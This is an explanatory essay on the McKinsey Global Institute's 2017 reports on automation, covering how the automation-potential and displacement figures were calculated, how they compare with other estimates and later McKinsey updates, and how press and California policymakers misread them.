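# The McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 reports on automation and jobs

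## What are the two reports, and what did they claim?

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of McKinsey & Company, the management consulting firm. In 2017 it published two reports on automation, meaning the use of machines and software to do paid work in place of people. The first, *A Future That Works*, came out in January and dealt mainly with what machines could do. MGI estimated that technology already demonstrated at the time could take over about half the hours people worldwide spend at paid work. The second came out at the end of the year and dealt with what might happen to workers by 2030. In its fastest scenario, machines take over work equal to 800 million full-time jobs, compared with 400 million in the middle scenario and 10 million in the slowest.

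These numbers measure different things, but journalists and politicians soon began quoting them, often as if they were interchangeable. Most misreadings of the two reports start from this confusion.

### Authors, dates and funding

James Manyika, then a director of the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), and Michael Chui, an MGI partner, worked on both reports. Their co-authors included Mehdi Miremadi, a McKinsey partner, on the January report and Susan Lund, an economist and MGI partner, on the December one. The second report, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, is dated December 2017, but MGI put it online on November 28, so some of the first news stories about it appear to predate it.

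The January findings had already come out in pieces. MGI released its first results for the United States in late 2015, and Chui, Manyika and Miremadi added to them in a 2016 McKinsey Quarterly article, *Where machines could replace humans—and where they can’t (yet)*. At that stage they estimated that existing technology could automate 45 percent of paid activities in the United States. The January report's 49 percent is a worldwide figure, so the increase does not mean that MGI had become more optimistic about the technology.

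MGI states in its reports that McKinsey's partners fund its research and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. That rules out the problem of a client paying for a conclusion, but not the problem that the partners themselves earn money by advising companies on automation. The 2016 article barely separates research from advice. It cites McKinsey's "work with manufacturers" as evidence that some factories use automation heavily and others barely at all, and it ends by urging executives to find out where automation could transform their organizations and to make a plan. It recommends a heat map of the activities a company could automate, much like the one it uses to present its findings for the whole economy.

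A consultancy in that position has some reason to find that automation matters a great deal and that well-advised firms can manage it. It is hard to tell from outside whether this influenced the numbers. The institute also makes points that would make a client less eager to automate, such as that plentiful cheap labor could be a decisive argument against automating at all.

### What MGI counted

MGI divided some 800 occupations into about 2,000 work activities, such as greeting customers, and assessed whether a machine could do each one. It drew the descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and requirements of occupations. It combined these with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to estimate how much time people across the economy spend on each activity. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, whose 2013 study was then the best-known estimate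 of this kind, had rated whole occupations instead.

Retail sales shows why the unit of analysis matters. In an ordinary week a salesperson may stock shelves, package goods for shipping, record sales, and help a customer choose shoes. Machines already did versions of the first three in 2016. Advising on shoes takes judgment and emotional intelligence, which McKinsey Quarterly considered much harder to automate. After weighting each activity by the time it takes, McKinsey Quarterly concluded that machines could do 47 percent of a retail salesperson's work, 86 percent of the work of bookkeepers, accountants and auditing clerks in retail, and 53 percent of the work in the sector as a whole.

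That 47 percent is what MGI calls technical automation potential, the share of work time spent on activities that could be automated by adapting currently demonstrated technology. It doesn't account for the cost of adapting the technology or whether anyone is likely to pay for it. Hotels and restaurants had the highest potential of any US sector in the 2016 figures, at 73 percent, because so much of the work consists of cooking, serving and cleaning in predictable surroundings. But restaurant cooks earned about $10 an hour on average, and MGI conceded that saving their wages might not justify the cost of the machines. Bookkeepers were scarcer and better trained, and automating their work required mostly software and an ordinary computer. High potential was therefore much more likely to lead to actual automation in bookkeeping than in cooking.

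Adoption is the share of work time that machines have actually taken over by a given date. It depends on wages, prices, law and what the public will tolerate. Patients, for example, may not accept a robot in place of a nurse, even for the parts of the job it could do. MGI had to model adoption for 2030, and its scenarios differ mainly in the speed of adoption MGI assumed.

Automation potential also changes over time, since it is defined by current technology. In 2016 McKinsey calculated that if computers came to understand everyday language about as well as the median person, the potential would rise from 53 to 60 percent in retail and from 43 to 66 percent in finance and insurance. McKinsey has since replaced its US estimate; *Agents, robots, and us* puts the potential at more than half of current US work hours and adds that this is "not a forecast of job losses."

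The December report also uses the terms "full-time equivalent" (FTE) and "displaced worker." One FTE is the hours of one full-time worker, so two half-time jobs make one FTE. MGI counts one displaced worker for each FTE of hours that machines have taken over, not for each person who has lost a job.

Suppose a chain of shops employs 100 full-time salespeople. If their work has an automation potential of 47 percent, machines could in principle do the work of 47 of them. By 2030 the chain has installed systems that handle 15 percent of the hours, mostly stocktaking and record-keeping. Adoption is then 15 percent, and MGI counts 15 workers as displaced, whether the chain dismissed 15 people, left vacancies open as staff retired, or kept all 100 and had them spend more time with customers. If some staff leave, a few may find sales jobs elsewhere, while others have to retrain, perhaps as care workers.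 Only those who retrain have changed what MGI calls their occupational category, one of 58 broad groups of occupations.

In at least one case, machines took over hours of work and the number of jobs still grew. American supermarkets installed bar-code scanners on a large scale in the 1980s, and McKinsey Quarterly cites an estimate that the scanners cut labor costs per store by 4.5 percent. Employment of cashiers still grew by more than 2 percent a year on average between 1980 and 2013. The example makes the definition easier to accept, but it is weak evidence for predicting what other technologies will do. It involves a single technology, which changed one part of the cashier's job, and the growth figure does not show how many cashiers the stores would have hired without scanners.

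### The headline figures

The table below shows the main results of both reports. Where a row from the December report has three values, they are for MGI's slowest, middle and fastest adoption scenarios (which it calls latest, midpoint and earliest), in that order.

| Report | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January | Work time worldwide that demonstrated technology could automate | 49% |
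| January | Occupations that machines could take over entirely | under 5% |
| January | Occupations in which machines could do at least 30% of the activities | about 60% |
| January | When machines will actually do half of today's work activities | around 2055, give or take 20 years |
| December | Share of work automated by 2030 | 0%, 15% or 30% |
| December | Displaced workers by 2030, in FTEs | 10, 400 or 800 million |
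| December | Workers who need a new occupational category by 2030 | under 10, 75 or 375 million |

The first two rows show that machines could do half of all work but take over hardly any occupations. This is because MGI counted an occupation as fully automatable only if machines could do every activity in it, and very few jobs are that uniform. In the 2016 article, the highest automatable share for any occupation was 90 percent, for welders, cutters, solderers and brazers in manufacturing. The share was below 30 percent for registered nurses and 13 percent for dental hygienists. Most occupations, like retail sales, mix activities that machines could do with others that they couldn't, so the third row, with its 60 percent of occupations, gives the best idea of what MGI thought automation would look like. The 2016 article predicted that very few occupations would vanish within a decade and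 that nearly all would change to some degree.

"Half" appears twice in the January results, with different meanings. The 49 percent figure is the share of work activities that machines could have done in 2017, regardless of cost. Separately, MGI estimated that machines would actually be doing half of the activities people did in 2017 by 2055, with a range of 2035 to 2075. A reader who confuses the two can easily conclude that half of all jobs were about to disappear.

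The January and December figures measure four different things. The 49 percent is the share of the world's work that MGI considered it technically possible for machines to do already. The 15 percent is the share they would take over by 2030 if adoption follows the middle path, less than a third of the 49 percent. The 400 million is that 15 percent expressed as full-time jobs, which implies a world workforce of about 2.7 billion. (The slowest scenario's 10 million is about 0.4 percent of that workforce, which rounds to the zero in the table.) The 75 million is the number of people who would have to move to a different kind of work.

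Faster adoption raises the number of workers who must retrain for a new occupational category much more sharply than the number displaced. Between the midpoint and the fastest scenario, the number displaced doubles from 400 to 800 million, while the number who need a new category rises fivefold, from 75 to 375 million. MGI expected demand for many kinds of work to keep growing. Where that growth exceeds the hours lost to machines, people can stay in their line of work. With faster automation, the losses exceed the growth in more categories, and in those categories each additional displaced job forces someone to move to a different one.

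### Scenarios, and the expectation of new work

MGI presented the December figures as scenarios, said they were not a forecast, and attached no probability to any of them. The slowest and fastest scenarios span a range that MGI considered plausible, from almost no automation by 2030 to automation of nearly a third of all work. The 400 million figure comes from the midpoint between them, which is not necessarily the most likely outcome.

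The result is usually quoted as "between 400 and 800 million", which is the range from the midpoint to the fastest scenario. MGI used that range in its own summary. It leaves out the slowest scenario, so anyone who sees only this range will naturally take 400 million for the minimum, when MGI's minimum was 10 million.

MGI did not expect mass unemployment, because in most of its scenarios rising incomes and other sources of demand create enough new work by 2030 to offset the work that machines take over. It expected the difficulty to be that many people would be trained for the wrong jobs, even in countries with enough jobs overall. In the scenario with the fastest automation, 375 million people, about one in seven workers worldwide, would have to move into a different kind of work by 2030.

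## How was the figure of about half of all work calculated?

MGI calculated its 49 percent figure with simple arithmetic. Almost everything open to dispute is in the scores it gave to about 2,000 work activities. Those scores depend on many small judgements about what an activity requires and how well machines perform.

### Scoring activities and machines

The activities came from the 2014 version of O*NET. To compare work as different as packing boxes and advising clients, MGI described each activity in terms of 18 human capabilities. One is sensory perception. Eight are cognitive: recognizing known patterns, generating new ones, logical reasoning, planning, creativity, retrieving information, coordinating with others and presenting results. Two concern language (understanding and producing it), three concern emotions (sensing, reasoning about and responding to them), and four are physical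 (fine motor skill, gross motor skill, navigation and mobility).

MGI scored each activity from 0 to 3 on every capability, which produced some 36,000 scores. A 0 means that the activity does not need the capability, while 1, 2 and 3 stand for below-median, median and top-quartile human performance. An algorithm produced the first scores by matching keywords to the activities' titles, and MGI's researchers then corrected them by hand. The basic approach dates from *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, the interim findings that Chui, Manyika and Miremadi published in McKinsey Quarterly in November 2015. The researchers also adjusted the required levels for occupations with unpredictable surroundings, since a robot that can carry boxes along a warehouse aisle may be useless on a building site.

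MGI then scored existing technology on the same scale. An activity counted as automatable only if machines reached the required level on every capability it needed. Suppose, using invented scores, that helping a customer choose shoes takes median language understanding, median skill at sensing emotions and a little dexterity. If machines have the dexterity but their language understanding is below median, all the time salespeople spend on this activity counts as not automatable. All of that time would count as automatable if machines just reached the required level on all three.

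### Adding up the hours

MGI sorted the activities into seven groups. The last column below shows each group's share of working time multiplied by the share of that time machines could handle.

| Group of activities | Share of US work time | Share of that time automatable | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 7% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Applying expertise | 14% | 18% | 2.5 |
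| Dealing with stakeholders | 16% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 12% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Collecting data | 17% | 64% | 10.9 |
| Processing data | 16% | 69% | 11.0 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 18% | 81% | 14.6 |
| All activities | 100% | | 46 |

MGI calculated a total of 46 percent for the United States. The bottom three groups take up about half of American working time and account for almost 80 percent of that total, so the headline figure depends mainly on whether MGI scored those three correctly. The setting also matters a great deal, since the two kinds of physical work scored 81 percent and 26 percent.

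For 45 other countries, MGI applied the activity ratings from its American analysis to each country's own mix of jobs. It did not examine how people in those countries do their jobs, so the worldwide figure is three points higher than the American one only because people elsewhere hold different jobs.

### Why other researchers found 47 percent and 9 percent

MGI's result is close to the 47 percent that Frey and Osborne published in 2013 only by coincidence, though readers often take the second number as confirmation of the first. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. They labelled 70 of the 702 by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about, and used a statistical classifier to estimate a probability for the others. The classifier relied on nine O*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They called an occupation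 high-risk if its probability was above 70 percent, and 47 percent of American employees worked in such occupations.

A probability of automation for a whole occupation is hard to interpret. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, asked whether "87 percent automatable" means that every task in a job is 87 percent automatable or that 87 percent of the tasks are fully automatable. They tried to work back from occupations to tasks, assuming that similar tasks should have similar probabilities, and some results looked odd. Frey and Osborne gave compensation and benefits managers a 96 percent chance of automation, while the tasks of related jobs implied about 9 percent. They also gave computer programmers 48 percent and developers of software applications 4 percent, although the two jobs share many tasks.

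In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected instead that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which workers in 21 countries described their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a probability for each worker instead of each occupation. With the same 70 percent cut-off, only 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both on average across the countries and in the United States. This result isn't an independent check on Frey and Osborne, since it relies on their probabilities, but it does show how much of the 47 percent came from treating everyone in an occupation alike.

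Suppose machines could do 60 percent of the combined hours of 100 clerks in one occupation, but only 10 of the clerks have jobs that consist almost entirely of automatable tasks. Frey and Osborne would count all 100 jobs as at risk if the occupation scored above their cut-off. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn would count about 10, and MGI would count hours equal to 60 jobs. All three counts could be correct for the same clerks. MGI's closest equivalent to Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9 percent is its finding that machines could take over fewer than 5 percent of occupations entirely.

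### How reliable are the scores and the time shares?

MGI's approach has one advantage over a single probability per occupation, because anyone who disagrees can point to the activity or capability where they think the mistake is. It still involves a great deal of judgement. To show what machines could already do, McKinsey Quarterly in 2015 cited Amazon's Kiva robots, which filled warehouse orders roughly four times faster than the company's previous system, and IBM's Watson, which could suggest treatments for some diseases. Both count as demonstrated technology, but the evidence for them differs in quality. The Kiva robots are good evidence because they were doing the job commercially and someone had measured the result. Watson's ability to suggest treatments is little evidence of whether a doctor should follow them.

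Keyword matching adds a different sort of error. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, the 2023 update of these estimates, gives "communicating with others about operational plans or activities" as an example of an activity. An algorithm can detect from this title that the work needs language, but not whether the conversation is a routine handover between shifts or an argument with a supplier who has missed a deadline. Manual corrections will have caught some of these cases, though a researcher reading the same short title has little more information.

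The table gives a rough idea of how much such errors matter. If machines could do 60 percent of predictable physical work instead of 81, the American total would fall from 46 to about 42 percent. If MGI had scored the bottom three groups 20 points too high, the total would be 36 percent. So a few bad scores would still leave the total near half, but consistent optimism about machines could mean the true figure is well below that.

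The time shares are estimates too. O*NET records how often workers perform a task, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", but not how long the task takes. Answering the phone ten times a day may take less time than one piece of data analysis. Brandes and Wattenhofer converted the frequencies into shares of time in 2016, but the results can be implausible. They estimated that judges spend 2.7 percent of their time on weddings and only 5.1 percent writing decisions on cases.

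Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, tried to supply the missing durations. They had a language model compare pairs of tasks in the same occupation and judge which takes longer to do once. They then solved for durations that fit those rankings and, at the recorded frequencies, add up to a normal working day. The share of working time that is exposed to language models can differ a lot from the share of tasks. By an established measure, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including keeping treatment records and drawing up treatment plans, but the exposed tasks take only 16 percent of the therapist's working time. Reweighting by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations that rank as most exposed.

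This supports MGI's decision to weight by time, which many later researchers did not do. It also suggests that crude time shares can be badly wrong for a particular occupation. The economy-wide total is probably safer, because errors in different occupations partly cancel out. They would not cancel if frequent but brief paperwork made data work look bigger than it is in every occupation. Even then the effect would be modest, because moving five percentage points of working time from data work to dealing with stakeholders lowers the American total by a little over two points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues relied on a language model to estimate how long tasks take, although they checked its estimates against data from workers in several occupations.

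### American tasks in other countries

Applying American ratings to 45 other countries means assuming that a shop assistant in India does roughly the same things as one in Ohio, and that machines can do any task in India that they can do in Ohio.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tested the second assumption by having a language model classify 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if available technology could credibly take over a meaningful part of the labor under local conditions. In low-income economies, 43.2 percent of task-country pairs were exposed by the American benchmark but not by the local one, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income economies. The share of tasks exposed ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China.

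A language model's output about South Sudan is not strong evidence by itself, so the comparison with real firms matters more. Garg and colleagues used their scores to predict the level of firms' technology in countries they had left out of the estimation. Their scores predicted it more accurately than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, with errors about 13 percent smaller overall.

MGI can reasonably reply that technical automation potential leaves out cost on purpose. Low wages and scarce capital enter its model later, when it estimates adoption, and much of what Garg and colleagues measure is economic feasibility of that kind. The reply covers wages better than it covers records and infrastructure, since even cheap software can't process invoices in a firm that keeps no digital records. The worldwide figure of 49 percent is best read as the share of work machines could do if every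 country had American working conditions, which the poorest countries are far from having. That assumption may not inflate the estimate at all for China, which has the world's largest workforce.

The assumption about the shop assistant remains untested by this work, since Garg and colleagues gave every country the same American list of tasks.

### Taking jobs apart

MGI's calculation assumes that a machine could take over one activity in a job without changing the others. In practice, activities often depend on each other. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature also notices that the patient seems confused, which would be missed if an automatic thermometer replaced the nurse's check. Automating one activity can also create new work, such as checking the machine's output. In McKinsey's own example from 2023, a machine might at first only draft tests and evaluations of student work for a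 university teacher of English literature, who then edits them, and MGI's measure doesn't count that editing.

McKinsey Quarterly acknowledged in 2015 that automating activities would mean redesigning whole business processes. MGI accounted for this difficulty in its estimates of adoption, by allowing years for companies to turn a capability into a working system. That is defensible for a measure of potential, but it makes the total of separable activities closer to an upper limit than to the amount of work a company could hand over. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) also looked at entire workflows, and argued that the gains depend on redesigning these and not just individual tasks.

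### What progress in language changed

MGI had named language as a bottleneck from the start. In 2015 McKinsey Quarterly calculated that if machines understood language as well as the median person, they could do another 13 percent of American work activities, beyond the 45 percent already automatable. By McKinsey's later estimate, about 40 percent of activities need language understanding at that level. The gain is much smaller because better language understanding makes an activity automatable only if machines already have every other ability it requires. Much workplace conversation, for example, also requires some ability to read emotions, which 29 percent of activities required at roughly the median level.

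The improvement came sooner than MGI had expected. It had estimated that machines might match median human language understanding in 2027 at the earliest. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, McKinsey moved that date to 2023 and raised its estimate of the share of work that could be automated worldwide from about 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. It also estimated that machines would be doing half of today's work sometime between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The midpoint had been 2055 in the January report and was later revised to around 2053.

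Most of the increase was in work that had seemed hard to automate in 2017. The potential to automate applying expertise rose by 34 percentage points, and the potential to automate managing and developing people rose from 16 to 49 percent. Physical work changed much less. The 2023 estimate is the easiest to compare with the worldwide figure from 2017, because McKinsey used almost the same inventory of about 850 occupations and 2,100 activities and the same concept of technical potential. But the starting figure of 16 percent for managing people is well above the 9 percent in the American table, so the categories do not match exactly.

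In November 2025 McKinsey estimated that 57 percent of US work hours could be automated, 44 points of it by "agents" and 13 by "robots". It defines agents as any machines that do nonphysical work, including ordinary software, and robots as any that do physical work, so the 44 points don't measure what AI agents in the usual sense can do. McKinsey also estimates that about two-thirds of work hours are nonphysical and that a third of those draw on social and emotional skills. Two-thirds of two-thirds is 44 percent, so the estimate for agents is close to what it would be if machines could do all the nonphysical work that doesn't draw on those skills.

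The 2025 figure of 57 percent is for the United States and should be compared with the 46 percent of 2017, which also measures technical automation potential. The 2023 range of 60–70 percent is for the world, so the lower figure in 2025 does not mean that machines got worse. However, splitting the 2017 and 2025 figures into physical and other work reveals a problem. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures, counting the two physical groups in the 2017 table as physical work.

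| US work | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work, as a share of hours | 30% | 35% |
| Share of physical work that machines could do | 59% | 37% |
| Other work, as a share of hours | 70% | 65% |
| Share of other work that machines could do | 40% | 68% |
| All work that machines could do | 46% | 57% |

The jump in nonphysical work is what one would expect from machines' progress in language. Robots did not lose abilities between 2017 and 2025, so technology can't explain the drop in physical work. Part of the drop may come from classifying work as physical or nonphysical differently. Another likely reason is that McKinsey became stricter about dexterity. In 2025 it wrote that most physical work still needs fine motor skills and situational awareness that machines can't reliably reproduce. If that is a reason, the 81 percent for predictable physical work, the largest contribution to the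 2017 total, was too high.

The 2015 calculation implied that machines with good language understanding could do 58 percent of American work, and ten years later McKinsey estimated 57 percent. The totals are close partly because a lower estimate for physical work offset a larger gain elsewhere, so the match is weaker evidence that the 2015 calculation was right. For the same reason, the 11-point rise since 2017 probably understates how far machines advanced in office work.

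## How were the figures used in policy debate, and how do they compare with events since?

Officials' use of MGI's figures is clearest in California. McKinsey gave the figures directly to public bodies there, and one of those bodies explained how it derived its own estimate from them.

### California

In June 2017 McKinsey briefed southern California's regional planners on the January report. Kane's slides, *A future that works* (2017), give the shares of occupations that machines could take over entirely (under 5 percent) or in substantial part (about 60 percent). Kane also plots a fast and a slow path of adoption, and warns in the heading that adoption "will take decades" and that its timing is very uncertain, so the planners got the main caveats along with the numbers. Kane proposes no policy, but makes a case for automation in one chart by comparing the extra productivity growth it would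 bring, 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year over fifty years, with the 0.3 percent from the steam engine.

The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state agency that advises California's governor and legislature, held a hearing on AI and jobs in January 2018. The McKinsey Global Institute submitted the executive summary of its December report. The summary includes the slowest scenario of 10 million, the statement that the research was not meant as a forecast, and a page on what could make the results too high or too low.

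The Little Hoover Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2018) included little of that. It describes the impact of AI as ranging from "job losses of 5 percent" to changes in up to 60 percent of jobs, and cites the January report for both. MGI's 5 percent was a share of occupations, not jobs, and it measured what machines were able to do, not expected losses.

The Commission then estimated that AI could affect between 1 and 11 million jobs in California. According to an endnote, the range comes from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, MGI's 5 percent and the state's 18.8 million employed people. Five percent of 18.8 million is about 1 million, but 47 percent is only 8.8 million. The 11 million fits MGI's 60 percent instead, the share of occupations in which machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities. If the Commission used that figure, the two ends of the range measure different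 things, since the bottom is the number of people whose entire job machines could do and the top is the number who might see a third of their work change. When the report came out, YubaNet (2018) quoted the Commission's chair, Pedro Nava, repeating the range with the date 2030, which MGI did not attach to either of its percentages.

Elsewhere the Commission cites the December report for the loss of 39 million American jobs by 2030 and the displacement of about 23 percent of workers. Both figures express the same estimate, which comes from the report's midpoint scenario, a detail the Commission doesn't mention. The Commission lists the estimate among those of experts who expect "moderate job loss", although the report had led to some of the most alarming headlines on the subject a year earlier.

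The Commission used all this to argue for urgency. It recommended an AI adviser in the governor's cabinet, AI officers in state agencies, more training, apprenticeships for workers whose jobs AI might displace, and better employment surveys. Hardly any of these recommendations depends on whether the right number is 1 million or 11 million, and the Commission admitted that the effect on California was hard to predict without better data. It also quoted MGI's Michael Chui as saying the issue was "mass redeployment", so it conveyed MGI's main message better than its numbers.

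MGI later had a more direct part in the state's planning, when James Manyika co-chaired the California Future of Work Commission (2019) with Mary Kay Henry, president of a large service workers' union. The role gave him a say in the commission's agenda, but it doesn't show that MGI's estimates determined any policy.

### Think tanks, governments and basic income

Outside California, people often encountered the figures secondhand. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, a review for an MIT task force, writes that the December report "importantly guided the public debate" through the press and other think tanks. His example is a 2019 Brookings Institution report that combined MGI's ratings of occupations with local employment data and found 25 percent of American jobs, or 36 million, highly exposed to automation. Wolters also lists a January 2019 news headline that described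 automation as "threatening 25% of jobs in the US". The headline was three steps removed from MGI's scores for individual activities, and readers could not tell from it that those scores ignored cost.

Governments seem to have used the Oxford study more often. The New Statesman reports that President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted Frey and Osborne's method, and that an architect of Finland's 2017–18 basic income trial cited their study. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, counts both MGI reports among the publications that got the most attention from the media and policymakers, and complains that people often cite such predictions uncritically.

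MGI's work entered the argument over basic income through Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Yang proposed paying every American adult $1,000 a month because, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, he believed technology would take the jobs of one in three American workers within 12 years. AIER, a free-market think tank, quotes his website attributing the claim to McKinsey. AIER objected that the only "third" it could find in a McKinsey report was the displacement rate in the hardest-hit counties, and that Yang should say a quarter.

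AIER was reading a different McKinsey report. The more likely source is the December 2017 summary, which says that up to a third of the American workforce, or 54 million people out of 166 million, may need to find work in new occupations in the fastest scenario. At the midpoint it is 16 million, or about a tenth. If this was Yang's source, the campaign presented an upper limit as a prediction and counted people changing occupations as lost jobs. AIER's "quarter" is close to MGI's midpoint for displacement, so both sides were using genuine McKinsey numbers, but for different things. The New Statesman later cited what looks like the same third to reassure readers, reporting that McKinsey had found "only a third" of roles in rich countries to be at risk.

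MGI itself neither endorsed nor rejected basic income. Its summary lists basic income among the ideas people were exploring to supplement incomes, along with broader minimum wages and pay tied to productivity.

### How 800 million became the headline

Within a day of the December report's release, the top of its range was in the headlines. Meyer wrote in Fortune's *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs* (2017) that between 400 and 800 million jobs "will be automated by 2030". An agency story, TechCentral's *Automation could kill 800m jobs worldwide* (2017), was more careful in its text and said that as many as 800 million workers "may lose their jobs". Public Radio of Armenia's *Robots to take 800 million jobs by 2030*, which relayed the BBC's version, said that up to 800 million "will lose their jobs". None of these stories mentions the slowest scenario in its opening.

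Several of these journalists also describe 800 million as about a fifth of the world's workers, including Gray, in *The robots are coming* (2017), on the World Economic Forum's website. MGI's own figure was 30 percent of a 2030 workforce of 2.66 billion in 46 countries. The journalists apparently divided by the labor force of the whole world.

MGI shares the blame with the press. Its summary states that 400 to 800 million "individuals" could be displaced and "need to find new jobs", although a footnote defines jobs as full-time equivalents. On a page about the study's limits, MGI acknowledges its "strong assumption" that each automated hour means an hour less of paid work. A reporter would have had to read both passages to learn that the 800 million were not people losing their jobs. Meyer does end with Susan Lund's remark that there would be enough jobs for everyone in most scenarios, which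 was closer to MGI's conclusion than the headline was.

### What MGI recommended

MGI argued that governments should not respond to these figures by slowing automation, because that would sacrifice the productivity growth that makes new jobs possible. It advised businesses to adopt automation early. It said governments should keep demand strong, including by investing in infrastructure, retrain workers in mid-career, make it easier to change jobs, and support people's incomes while they do. MGI thought this might take an effort in many countries on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War.

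MGI's case for retraining has a gap, which it partly acknowledges. Its main precedent is the expansion of American high schools, which raised enrollment among 14- to 17-year-olds from 18 percent in 1910 to 73 percent in 1940. MGI admits that there are few examples of successfully retraining mid-career workers on such a scale, and that most rich countries had been cutting public spending on training for two decades. Yet the economic model that MGI used to project employment and wages to 2030 produces good results only if displaced workers find new jobs within about a year. If some of them take years, unemployment rises for a time and average wages in 2030 are lower than in the model's baseline.

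### Too alarming or too reassuring?

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes pro-innovation policies, also testified at the Little Hoover Commission's January 2018 hearing. *Testimony of Robert D. Atkinson* (2018) described the debate over AI and jobs as a "panic cycle" in which researchers, consultants and journalists gain attention by making ever larger claims. He mainly criticized the Oxford estimate of 47 percent. ITIF estimated that only about 8 percent of American jobs were at high risk by 2024. To support his case, he cited MGI's 2011 finding that American employment and productivity had usually grown together since 1929.

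The historical part of that argument is strong, since earlier waves of technology did not cause lasting mass unemployment. The technical part looks much weaker now, because Atkinson expected AI to remain a set of narrow abilities and said that designing a marketing campaign, for example, would be extremely hard to automate.

Others objected more to MGI's methods than to the size of its numbers. Frey told the New Statesman that McKinsey's analysis was "a complete black box", and McKinsey replied that its reports describe the methods in detail. Wolters read the technical appendix and found it "disappointingly vague" on how the algorithm rated tasks. He also complains that studies of this kind ignore the jobs that higher productivity creates. That is wrong about the December report, much of which is about new demand for labor. Lippolis doubts that estimates of automatability are much use, because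 even the good ones need very complex models and produce very uncertain results.

The worry that MGI's picture was too optimistic came mainly from the labor side and was more about the quality of jobs than their number. Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation told legislators in March 2018 that a unionized truck driver who loses that job to automation might end up in temporary, low-paid gig work for Amazon. That move would not change a net count of jobs. Flocks was not addressing MGI, but MGI recommends the gig economy in its summary as a source of "new work opportunities" that helps the labor market adjust. Annette Bernhardt, a labor researcher at Berkeley, told the Commission that large-scale automation might not come soon. She expected more workers to be affected by smaller changes, such as technology that reduces the skill a job requires and therefore its pay.

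These objections seem to me compatible with Atkinson's, as the number of jobs can hold up while many of them get worse.

### Later estimates

MGI has since raised its estimates for the United States. Press reports on its 2021 study of work after the pandemic put displacement by 2030 at 45 million, up from the 39 million estimated in 2017. In *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), MGI estimated that 29.5 percent of American work hours could be automated by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. The lower figure is close to the 2017 estimate of 23 percent, so generative AI accounts for essentially all of the increase. MGI had warned in December 2017 that faster progress in machines' language abilities could make its estimates too low.

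The 2023 report also projected that another 12 million Americans would change occupations by 2030, after 8.6 million had done so between 2019 and 2022. Many of those earlier moves followed the closure of restaurants, shops and hotels in the pandemic. Because many people change occupations for reasons unrelated to automation, it is hard to check MGI's estimates by counting such moves.

### What has happened to jobs

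Two groups have compared Frey and Osborne's predictions with what happened next. Coelli and Borland, in *Behind those headlines* (2019), examined American employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. The older theory that computers replace routine tasks explained the changes better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities did, and adding the probabilities to it did not improve the explanation. Employment in personal care, which Frey and Osborne had rated as high-risk, nearly doubled.

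ITIF's *Oops* extends the comparison to 2021 and finds a weak correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its loss of jobs, which accounts for about 7 percent of the differences in job loss between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk ranking, grew 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell 8.9 percent.

Neither comparison tests MGI's figures directly, since MGI used a different method and its scenarios run to 2030. Both comparisons end before ChatGPT's release, and Frey and Osborne had claimed only that automation would become technically possible. Still, the results give some reason for caution about MGI's figures, because its ratings, like Frey and Osborne's, start from O*NET's short task descriptions.

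ITIF adds that the American economy gained 16 million jobs after 2013, and concludes that robots did not reduce the number of jobs. Even if that is right, the gain is weak evidence about displacement as MGI defines it. MGI's midpoint of 39 million displaced American workers over 14 years comes to about 2.8 million a year, while Americans leave or lose roughly 60 million jobs a year for all reasons. Displacement on that scale could easily go unnoticed in the total, especially if new jobs replaced the old ones, as MGI expected.

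Wolters describes a study by Dauth and colleagues, who followed a million workers in Germany from 1994 to 2014. Each additional robot meant two fewer manufacturing jobs, and robots accounted for 23 percent of the decline in manufacturing employment. Job growth elsewhere, mainly in services, made up for the losses, so the study found no effect on total employment. Manufacturers hired fewer young people rather than pushing existing workers out of their jobs.
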